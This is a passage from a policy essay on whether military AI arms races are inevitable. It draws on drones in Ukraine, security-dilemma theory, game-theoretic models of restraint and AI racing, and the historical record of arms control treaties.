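The American record shows all of these causes. Replicator was meant to provide large numbers of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific, which is good evidence that it was a reaction to China. But the recent enthusiasm for drones comes at least as much from other countries' wars. Ukraine and Israel both launched drone attacks from behind enemy lines, and Iran showed how cheap drones can overwhelm a target. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Task & Purpose that $100,000 drones were "destroying multi-million dollar radars".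 An army would want to respond to that threat even without competition from China.

The spending also has domestic motives. The Pentagon planned to spread out its drone spending partly to keep production lines open, and Hegseth promoted the $350 billion package as a way to expand the defence industry. Domestic politics can also hold spending back. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to limit the Autonomous Warfare Group's funds, along with Hegseth's travel budget, until the Pentagon submitted overdue reports. The second term in Richardson's model applied in November, when Republican senators worried about debt gave up on the package even though China had not become any less threatening.

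In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang take the opposite view to Scharre. They think that arms race dynamics in military AI are already observable, and that smaller wars speed them up because armies test new systems in them and others learn from the results. They point to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which already exchange this kind of knowledge. However, they state that their probabilities concern only the direction of an effect, while Scharre's test is entirely about size. Both could be right if rivals are pushing each other to expand their military AI, but not yet hard enough to cause an abnormal build-up.

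Reaction and modernisation can be hard to tell apart when states learn from the same war. If the US Army buys drones because of what it saw in Ukraine, and China's army does the same, neither is at first reacting to the other. Each may then notice the other's purchases and speed up, so that rivalry sustains a build-up that began with a shared lesson.

### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

The reactions between Russia and Ukraine are easy to see, because each side tries out its countermeasures on the other every day. Both had used drones in their conflict since 2014, but production rose sharply after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. According to figures cited by Dasdan, Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and was forecast to produce more than 4.5 million in 2025. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. If the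 Ukrainian forecast was correct, output doubled in a year, a growth rate ten times Wallace's threshold.

Human pilots fly most of these drones by radio, so both armies invested heavily in jamming. By one estimate that Dasdan cites, about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because jamming blocks the signal or the target is out of range. If an exploding drone costs $700 and one in ten hits its target, each hit costs $7,000. If a $300 guidance module let the drone finish its attack after losing the link, and four in ten then hit, each hit would cost $2,500. The four-in-ten hit rate is only an illustration, and the module would not help with targets that are out of range, but even a modest improvement in the hit rate would cover the module's cost.

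Developers responded in this way. By late 2025 some Ukrainian drones could pursue and strike a target without further human involvement once they had locked on, and drone makers on both sides were experimenting with systems that recognise targets on their own. Such systems could choose the target as well as complete the attack. Ukraine's defence minister explained the effort by pointing to the rivalry, saying that "we must outperform Russia in every technological cycle".

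This is the best evidence for premise 3 because the countermeasure came first, the response dealt with it specifically, and the people responsible gave it as their reason. This also fits the biological sense of an arms race that Scharre allowed, since better jamming and better guidance can leave neither army ahead.

Autonomy was not the only possible answer to jamming, however. Russia, and then Ukraine, also fielded drones that need no AI and are controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable trailing behind them. Jammers cannot break that link, and the pilot stays in control until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or snap, so it does not suit every mission, but both armies, under extreme pressure, used these drones in large numbers.

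The case is also limited as evidence about states at peace. It is not an arms race by Huntington's definition, because the two countries are at war. Russia and Ukraine would have produced many of their drones even without reacting to each other's, since both armies need something to fire at soldiers and vehicles, and a drone can replace a scarce artillery shell. Dasdan accepts that the case cannot show whether an agreement would have held, because the two sides had none about drones, and that a mutual limit might have favoured one of them.

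The United States and China do not jam each other's drones in battle, so neither gets this kind of daily feedback. Their planners have to guess what the other side has and whether it works. That could make their reactions slower and weaker, because when one side's weapon fails, nobody notices or exploits it. It could also make their reactions stronger, as in 1909, when Britain responded to an overestimate of how fast Germany was building battleships.

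### An innovation race

*Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (Schmid et al., 2025) suggests another label, "innovation race", for a contest in which states compete to be first with a technology and to gain the wealth and influence it brings. In an arms race, they compete for military superiority. The new label fits much of the contest between the United States and China. Private firms pay for most of the research, the two governments talk about growth and jobs as well as defence, and the chips, engineers and models they compete for are mostly civilian. Scharre came close to this view in 2021 when he accepted that states might be in a "technology race".

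The new label, "innovation race", suits AI as a whole better than it suits weapons. The contest between Russian jammers and Ukrainian guidance software is part of a war, not a race to innovate for its own sake, and a command for autonomous warfare exists to fight. The label may also make the competition sound safer than it is. If civilian progress reaches armed forces anyway, as premise 2 holds, an innovation race can produce AI weapons even if no government sets out to build more of them than its rival.

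The word "race" suggests a finish line and a prize for whoever gets there first, as with a patent, which only one inventor can hold. It fits AI less well if, as Ding and Dafoe argue, the military benefits of a general-purpose technology go to the countries that use it most widely. A government that believes in a finish line has a reason to hurry that it would not have if it were aiming for wide use.

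Even without a full arms race, the argument for inevitability holds if one state's advances make others more likely to build AI weapons. This is clearly true of Russia and Ukraine and probably true, to a lesser degree, of the United States and China. Because American weaponization is also driven by domestic causes and lessons from other wars, it would continue for a time even if China stopped, so restraint by one rival might not bring about restraint by the other.

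A state can also respond to a rival's weapon without building the same kind. Britain built battleships in response to rival battleships, but a state that fears a rival's autonomous drones can buy jammers, nets, decoys and guns. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request included $16.9 billion for drones and $14.4 billion for defences against them. Some of those defences would select and fire at targets on their own, so they would still be weaponized AI, though their purpose would be similar to that of the guns navies already use against missiles.

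## Whether a state can hold back while its rivals do not

Premise 4 is that no state can safely hold back alone. This could be true even if no government wanted a war. A government that only wants to keep what it has may still build AI weapons, because it cannot be sure what its neighbours will do with theirs.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for this problem in 1950. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained it by comparing states with householders. A householder who fears burglars can put bars on the windows without making honest neighbours worse off, but states seldom have such harmless options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do this could also seize German colonies and stop German trade. When Germany built a large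 fleet, British leaders saw it as a threat directed at Britain.

The dilemma gets worse if leaders do not know that they are in it. A government that thinks its peaceful intentions are obvious will take any objection to its weapons as a sign of aggression, because it assumes that only an aggressor would object. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that any country that felt threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. An American official who sees autonomous drones purely as a deterrent could misread Chinese alarm about them in the same way, and a Chinese official could misread American alarm.

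### Attack, defence and AI weapons

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is the offence-defence balance. Attack has the advantage when a state can destroy another's army and take its land more easily than it can defend its own. The second is whether weapons that protect a state can be told apart from weapons that threaten its neighbours.

The balance between attack and defense affects how strongly states need to react to each other. Suppose each side can cancel out $1 of new enemy weapons with 50 cents of its own. If A spends $100 million, B can restore its safety with $50 million, A can answer that with $25 million, and the sums soon become trivial. If it takes $2 to cancel out $1, B has to spend $200 million and A then has to spend $400 million. When attack has the advantage, a state may also do better by striking first, so it is dangerous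 to wait for clear evidence that a rival is arming.

It helps if offensive and defensive weapons are visibly different, because a peaceful state can then buy only defensive ones, and its neighbours can see that it has done so. If it later starts buying offensive weapons, they have some warning. Together, the two variables give four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
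|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Peaceful states have to arm as aggressors do, and arms races are likely | States still alarm each other, but all of them can be fairly safe at once |
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but an aggressor may still succeed | States can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

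Governments can misjudge whether attack or defence has the advantage. Most European leaders before 1914 thought attack did, but trenches and machine guns favoured defence. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, some analysts concluded that defence was dominant again because missiles costing $20,000 could destroy tanks costing half a million. Further study of the war cast doubt on this, and Jervis could not reach a firm judgement. Similar caution is sensible about whether drones in Ukraine favour attack or defence.

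AI weapons belong in different cells of the table. In Ukraine, small drones have made it dangerous for either army to move vehicles near the front, which helps the defender by Jervis's definition. But the drones in Operation Spiderweb destroyed aircraft far behind the front, though they could not occupy an airfield. A model that finds software flaws helps an intruder until the defenders find and repair the same flaws, after which it has helped the defenders.

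The stakes are highest with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that very advanced AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence nearly perfect. A state whose rival gained either ability could no longer count on being able to retaliate. James Fearon doubts that this will happen, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection about AI that could match people at most mental tasks. He argues that the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. The attacker would also have to rely on a plan it could not test under real conditions.

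This dispute matters a great deal for premise 4. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that states which can survive being cheated need not match every weapon their rivals build. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI might lose influence or a distant war, but no rival could safely invade it. The United States, China and Russia would then have more room to hold back than Ukraine has, though they are the states people usually have in mind when they say nobody can hold back. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, adds that what leaders believe about AI may matter more than what it can do, since a state that wrongly expects a rival to disarm it may attack first.

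Telling defensive AI weapons from offensive ones is harder than judging the offense-defense balance. Jervis's clearest examples of defensive weapons cannot move, such as forts and fixed guns, and his clearest examples of offensive ones depend on surprise. By this standard, an automatic gun bolted to the ground beside an air base is defensive. A drone that can fly 500 kilometres and find tanks by itself could be either, because it works equally well against invading tanks and tanks parked at home. A software update can also change which targets a drone looks for without changing its appearance. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that even civilian and military AI are often functionally identical.

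Most mobile AI weapons therefore belong in the top row of the table, where states alarm each other. Fixed defences against missiles and drones belong in the bottom row, so a state could decline to build long-range autonomous drones and still buy automated protection against them. Its security would then depend on whether that protection is cheap enough.

*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) uses a formal model to argue that a greater advantage for attack leads to better outcomes under some conditions. If so, even a government that knew exactly how AI had changed the balance between attack and defense could not tell from that alone how dangerous the future would be.

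### When arming makes sense

Making a rival less secure can make sense, since it may deter an attack. It becomes a mistake when the rival responds and both sides end up no safer than before, with less money or a worse kind of war to prepare for.

Glaser (2004) argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that when a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself, arming is the right policy even if it provokes a war. But when a build-up is poorly matched to the dangers the state faces, Glaser argues, the resulting race leaves the state less secure than restraint would have and makes war unnecessarily likely.

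Whether a state should hold back depends partly on what its rival wants. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state with military strength and a show of resolve. But the same measures may convince an insecure state that it was right to be afraid, and lead it to arm further.

Ukraine knows Russia's intentions, so advising it to hold back from drones that can survive jamming would make little sense. American and Chinese leaders are much less certain of each other's intentions. If China is greedy, American restraint could invite an attack on Taiwan, but if it is mainly insecure, an American build-up could lead China to build the weapons that the build-up was meant to counter. Premise 4 makes no distinction between these situations, but on Glaser's account either restraint or arming can be dangerous, depending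 on the situation.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory makes it possible to specify exactly when a state is better off holding back. Suppose two states each choose whether to build an AI weapon. Each values having the weapon alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, mutual arming at 2, and being the only one without the weapon at 1.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
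| **A arms** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and only 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and only 1 by holding back. Arming is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B, so both arm and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. If the two states play only once, premise 4 is correct.

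States deal with each other year after year, however, so a state that cheats has to consider how the other will respond. Suppose A and B agree to hold back, and each will arm permanently as soon as it sees the other arm. Let d be the discount factor, so that if d = 0.9, a benefit worth 1 next round is worth 0.9 now. Let n be the number of rounds a cheating state keeps its advantage before the other notices and responds.

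A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A cheat gets 4 for n rounds and 2 in every round after that, which is worth (4 − 2dⁿ)/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if:

3 ≥ 4 − 2dⁿ, which means dⁿ ≥ 0.5

The other state has to detect cheating before future payoffs lose more than half their value. If d is 0.9, d⁶ is about 0.53 and d⁷ about 0.48, so it has to detect cheating within six rounds. The limit is shorter for less patient states, at three rounds if d is 0.8 and one round if d is 0.5.

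In practice, inspectors would probably have some chance of catching a cheat each year, rather than always catching it after a fixed delay. Dasdan derives how high that chance must be to deter cheating, assuming that there are no false alarms and that the only punishment is a return to mutual arming. With the payoffs above and d = 0.9, about 11 percent a year is enough, because the cheat could lose its advantage at any time.

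These results are encouraging for restraint, but they depend on how much a state gains by having the weapon alone. If that were worth 10 instead of 4, dⁿ would have to be at least 0.875, and a state with a discount factor of 0.9 would have to catch a cheat within one round. If a secret lead let the cheat win outright, there would be no later rounds in which to punish it, so the threat of arming in response would not deter it. People who expect AI to bring sudden, decisive victories should therefore be much more pessimistic about restraint than people who, like Steckler after the war with Iran, think AI mostly helps armies do more of what they already do.

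Repeated play doesn't guarantee restraint even when the condition holds, because two states that expect each other to arm will still arm in every round. Jervis suggests that states could start by breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones. A state that gives up one minor type of weapon loses little if the other cheats, and it learns something about whether to trust the other with the next type. The mathematics doesn't establish how well states could detect forbidden AI weapons in practice.

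### The assurance game

Some states may not want to be the only one with an AI weapon. The weapon costs money and might malfunction, and its owner might prefer that nobody had one. Jervis describes this situation with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays in place, but a hunter who sees a rabbit can leave the others and be sure of a smaller meal. Each hunter would rather have the stag, but will chase the rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay.

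To turn the prisoner's dilemma into this game, suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 and arming against a restrained rival is worth 3, while the other two payoffs stay the same. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, then:

- holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 3p + 1
- arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Holding back is at least as good as arming if p is 0.5 or more. So a state in this game can reasonably hold back without any treaty or threat if it thinks its rival is at least as likely to hold back as to arm. Premise 4 is false for a state that is optimistic about its rival and true for a pessimistic one, even though both have the same preferences and the same weapons available.

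The 50 percent threshold depends on how bad it is for a state to lack the weapon when its rival has it. If that outcome were worth −5 instead of 1, a state would have to be 87.5 percent sure of its rival before it held back. If good defences raised its value to 1.8, the state would have to be only about 17 percent sure. American officials disagreed about how bad this outcome would be when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought that America could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought it would almost certainly be a catastrophe.

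The game leaves out a difficulty that Jervis stresses. A government that trusts its rival today may not trust whoever comes to power there in ten years, and no leader can bind a successor. A state that would need several years to catch up has to estimate whether its rival will keep holding back, as well as whether it is holding back now.

In recent models, developers of the most advanced AI face similar incentives. According to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of a shared disaster is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the others will stop first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers governments that can either pause completely or race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium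 on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

These conclusions do not apply directly to drones. A superintelligence that escaped control would threaten the state that built it as much as anyone else, so even a selfish government has a reason to stop. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle is terrible for the people inside but hardly endangers the government that sent it. The assurance game probably fits the automation of nuclear launch decisions much better, because an accidental launch could destroy both countries. Several governments have already given assurances against such automation. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless worry that a weaker nuclear state might automate its response if it feared losing its ability to retaliate, as the Soviet Union partly did with a system known as "dead hand".

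### Richardson's equations

The two games treat arming as a choice between yes and no. Richardson's equations describe how much each state arms. For two similar states with arms x and y, they are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here dx/dt is the rate of change of x. As before, k is the strength of the reaction to the rival, a is the restraining effect of cost, and g is everything else that makes a state arm.

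If k = 0.5, a = 1 and g = 10, two states with 20 units of arms each will stay at that level, because reaction to the rival's arms adds 10, cost subtracts 20 and other motives add 10. States that start below 20 build up to it, and states that start above it cut back. Each state would have only 10 units if the other had none, so the rivalry doubles their arms, but the buildup stops at 20.

If k rises to 1.2, the reaction at 20 units each adds 24, which is more than cost subtracts, and both stocks grow by 14 units per unit of time. At 100 units each, they grow by 30. Each state's new arms give the other more to react to, so both stocks grow without limit. The outcome depends on whether k is larger or smaller than a, and that may depend partly on Jervis's offence-defence balance. When defence is cheap, a state can answer its rival's new weapons with fewer of its own. Jervis thought Richardson's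 theory fitted the years before 1914 well, because leaders then believed that attackers had the advantage and reacted sharply to each other's budgets.

Under the same equations, if B held its arms at zero whatever A did, A would settle at 10 units, even with k at 1.2. B's restraint alone would thus stop a runaway race and, in the calmer case, halve A's arms. A would still keep some arms because it has other reasons for arming.

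Richardson's equations cannot show whether B would be safe, because they contain no term for the danger of being attacked and do not model decisions. They also do not show that some weaponization is inevitable. Both states keep some arms in these examples because g is 10, but g can also be zero or negative, for instance if the two states feel goodwill toward each other. With g at zero and k at 0.5, both would gradually disarm.

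### Races to build a dangerous technology

A state may worry about being second as well as about being unarmed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this worry affects safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

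Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams and μ is higher when the race depends more on skill. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the safety level is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. It increases with μ because a team gains little by cutting corners in a race that depends mostly on skill. When μ is 1, the formulas for the different amounts of information give the following risks of disaster.

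| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that knows its nearest rival is close behind cannot be very cautious without risking its lead. At lower enmity, though, the race can be safer when teams know every team's capability than when each knows only its own, as the middle row shows.

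Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a similar trade-off between safety and speed for states racing to develop a dangerous new military technology. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. In their model, states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but have more reason to hurry when they discover they are close.

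These models are in tension with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which better information about the rival makes restraint possible, but the two kinds of model concern different information. To keep an agreement, a state needs to know whether its rival has built a forbidden weapon. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race becomes more dangerous when states know how good their rivals' engineers are, which they don't need to know to keep an agreement. Ideally, an inspection would reveal only whether the weapon exists, but inspectors who can examine a weapon closely will usually learn something about the people who made it.

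Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states don't know what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is the problem because it makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps is worried about governments starting a war through miscalculation, while Brundage is also worried about accidents with unsafe technology.

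It is also unclear whether the leader or the laggard is more likely to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another formal model of states, finds that if competitors are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the opposite tendency among its subjects. States are not experimental subjects, but their leaders may well share the subjects' dislike of losing.

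The model by Armstrong and colleagues assumes that the first team to finish takes everything, which is its most doubtful assumption when applied to AI weapons. An army that fields a drone with better target recognition in March doesn't win the war if its enemy fields one in June. A discovery that breaks an enemy's codes fits the assumption better, and the pressure to make it first could be severe.

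### Competition in speed

The strongest argument for premise 4 is that a slower army may not get the chance to make its decisions, even if they would be better. This argument is behind Robert Work's question about rivals whose machines decide faster than people, even if they decide badly. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre accepts that people and machines working together would currently make the best decisions, but the argument applies if working together makes them slower.

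Suppose state A's missiles arrive 20 seconds after state B's radar detects them, but an officer in B needs 30 seconds to check the radar picture and approve a response. Even a good officer would respond too late to save the ship or base under attack, so B lets a machine decide. If B's automated weapons can also hit A's launchers within seconds, A has to automate its own response. Neither side gains a lasting lead, and both have less control than before. Navies have already taken the first step by defending ships with guns that can fire without an officer approving each response.

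Some Chinese scholars have imagined a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for people to follow. American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar". Scharre worries that people would lose control of such a war, which could then escalate further than anyone intended and be hard to stop. A president might agree to a ceasefire while the country's weapons were still attacking, or learn of an escalation only after the other side had responded to it.

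The speed of automated warfare undermines the restraint that repeated play makes possible. In the repeated game, a state that discovers cheating can arm in the next round and recover. An army that discovers in the first minute of a war that its enemy has automated may be defeated before it can catch up, so it has to prepare for automation even if it hopes the enemy will not automate. Being exploited would do so much damage that even a state that would prefer mutual restraint needs to be nearly certain that its rival will hold back before it does so itself.

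But very fast decisions are valuable only in some kinds of fighting. They matter a lot when a missile is about to hit a ship, and much less when an army is choosing which bridges to destroy next week. In the war with Iran, American software could already process far more targets than American forces struck. An enemy that chose targets even faster would have gained little unless it also had more aircraft and munitions.

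Commanders also have selfish reasons to want control. Scharre notes that armed forces want weapons they can trust and effective control over their own units. A general whose drones attack the wrong village, or keep firing after an order to stop, has a military problem as well as a moral one. Speed does not always make up for bad decisions. A machine that fires instantly at every decoy will soon run out of ammunition, and an enemy that understands how it reacts can provoke it.

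Work's argument can still hold if generals want control, because they may care more about not losing. But their wish for control makes some forms of automation more likely than others. An officer can let a machine respond to incoming missiles within a few kilometres of a ship and still insist on choosing targets on land. The pressure for speed is therefore a good reason to expect that states will automate close defence, even if they would prefer not to, but a much weaker reason to expect that they will have to let machines select people to attack.

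### Cutting tests to field weapons sooner

Competition can also tempt a state to field a weapon before it knows whether the weapon works. Scharre calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety. Machine learning makes this more dangerous, because a model can do well in every trial and then fail on a battlefield that differs from its training data. A 2019 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found that the Pentagon's methods for testing AI were nowhere near good enough to ensure that it was safe and worked as intended.

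Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashed during development, killing 30 service members. One danger was vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own disturbed air and loses lift. The programme planned 103 tests of this problem but flew only 33 because it was under pressure to stay on schedule. In April 2000 an Osprey entered vortex ring state and crashed, killing 19 people. The programme's manager later admitted that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could.

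The Osprey case shows that schedule pressure can kill people, but that pressure came from an American budget, not a foreign rival. It therefore supports only part of Scharre's argument. Armies cut tests when they are in a hurry, and competition between states is one of several possible causes. If anything, this makes the problem harder to solve, since an agreement with China would not remove funding deadlines in Washington.

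Slow bureaucracies can also rush weapons into production. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to its first operational deployment, yet production began before its first test flight. Armed forces are also used to accidents, which caused nearly 32 percent of deaths among American service members from 2006 to 2020. Officials who accept such losses as part of military life may also accept an unreliable drone, especially if they have persuaded themselves that the risk is small.

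A state can build an AI weapon without cutting tests, and this restraint often benefits the state even if its rivals cut theirs. If China fields an unreliable drone, America does not become safer by fielding an unreliable one too, because each army suffers when its own drones fail. The exception is a war in which a weapon that works half the time is much better than none. Ukraine has shortened its approvals for this reason, and it can correct mistakes quickly because its soldiers report from the front every day. An army at peace gets no such reports, so it needs the tests more.

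### Where the payoffs come from

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state has to arm because having the weapon alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. If those two values were swapped, the same state could hold back if it trusted its rival enough. Game theory shows what follows from such payoffs, but not what the payoffs are or how soon one state would notice that another had cheated. Dasdan thinks that AI development has the structure of a tragedy if certain conditions on the payoffs hold, but he acknowledges that nobody has measured the discount factor or the chance of detection, on which his result depends.

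Governments make the same kind of assumption when they decide whether to arm. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It compared three outcomes. If only Britain built a railway, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would be no worse off except for having spent a good deal of money. The memorandum concluded that Britain should build. Jervis noticed that it never mentioned a fourth possibility, that neither country would build a railway.

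## When states have given up or limited a weapon

Rival governments have sometimes both chosen not to build a weapon, an outcome that the British memorandum of 1903 left out. Their record is the best available test of premise 5, that no agreement can hold all states back.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) review attempts to limit weapons, from ancient India to the present. They count an attempt as a success if it changed what states built, deployed or used, even if some states broke the rules or the limit eventually lapsed. That is a fair standard for premise 5, because a treaty that worked for 14 years before lapsing still restrained states during that time.

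### Battleships and missile defences

In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to avoid a ruinously expensive naval race. It capped the total tonnage of each navy's largest warships. For every five tons it allowed Britain and the United States each, it allowed Japan three, and France and Italy less than two each.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships but provided for no inspectors, even though a navy that secretly built extra ones would have gained a real advantage. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites the British Admiralty's confidence that it would soon hear of a new battleship "from one source or another". Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so rivals had time to respond. The limits lasted 14 years, until Japan, which resented its smaller share, let them expire. While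 they were in force, the powers spent less on large warships but went on building other weapons.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles. A state with a good enough defence might have struck first and then shot down the few missiles its enemy had left. Each side used its own satellites and other intelligence to check that the other was complying. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and that this treaty's supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and national advantage. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it feared missiles from North Korea and Iran, which the treaty did not cover.

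### Gas and blinding lasers

An 1899 declaration banned projectiles that spread poison gas. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine. Germany argued that the attack was legal because the declaration covered only projectiles. Both sides were soon firing gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead, and did little to change the outcome.

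The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but let states keep them, and many governments reserved the right to reply in kind. In the Second World War the main powers held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas each and hardly used gas in battle. Governments could detect a gas attack without inspectors, and any government that began one could expect the same in return. Japan did use gas against China, which had no gas to use in return.

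The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bans making and keeping chemical weapons, and by 2022 its inspectors had verified the destruction of 99 percent of declared stockpiles. But the Syrian government used gas before and after it joined the convention, often against civilians who had no masks and could not retaliate.

In the early 1990s, governments worried that armies would soon have lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. A 1995 protocol to the CCW banned weapons designed to do this, before any army depended on them. The protocol has no inspections, and many armed forces could build such lasers, but Scharre and Lamberth found that none had fielded them. An army would gain little by breaking the ban, because it may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily.

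### Balloons, submarines and germs

Another declaration of 1899 banned dropping projectiles from balloons for five years, and a conference renewed it in 1907. Delegates feared attacks on undefended cities, but they could not foresee how useful aircraft would become or how hard they would be to stop. Anyone could see a violation, but the ban gave states no means of responding to one. A month into the First World War, a German zeppelin bombed Liège and killed nine civilians, and soon all sides were bombing cities.

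Treaties of 1930 and 1936 let navies keep submarines but required them to warn merchant ships before attacking and to provide for the crews' safety. These rules suited surface warships, but a submarine that surfaces to give a warning loses its main protection, and it has no room for another ship's crew. Britain made compliance even harder by arming its merchant ships, which could also report a submarine's position by radio.

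On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to obey the rules, but he loosened the order within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Scharre used this example to warn that armed forces may not keep using AI the way they first use it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed in a different way. It bans developing and keeping biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was building a huge secret programme when it joined, which gave it weapons that the United States had renounced. The programme continued into the 1990s, and Western governments learned its scale mainly from scientists who defected.

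### Landmines and New START

In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa that bans anti-personnel landmines. Its members have since removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. They must report on their stockpiles, but the treaty has no inspectors. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Russia's neighbours Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have withdrawn from the treaty. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of its war, although Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this.

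Finland plans to buy a million mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028. In *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, Zaghloul (2026) sees a tension between this purchase and Finland's support for international limits on AI. At €100 each, the mines are a cheap way to slow an invasion, but they also endanger civilians, which is the objection the campaigner Overton (2026) raises in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

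The five states left the treaty openly, so better inspections would not have kept them in. They had given up mines when they felt safer, and they changed their minds after Russia invaded Ukraine.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Either country could have gained an advantage by loading extra warheads onto existing missiles, so they checked each other's compliance through inspections and data exchanges as well as satellites. Russia suspended its part in these checks in 2023. By then, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, the two countries had abandoned treaties on intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe.

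New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the United States expects to face two major nuclear rivals, Russia and China, by 2030. A treaty with Russia alone no longer determines how many warheads American planners think they need.

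### Military value, horror and feasibility

According to Scharre and Lamberth, whether states give up or limit a weapon depends on how much they want a limit and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against the suffering it causes, its danger to civilians and the risk that it will make a crisis worse. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else does the same job.

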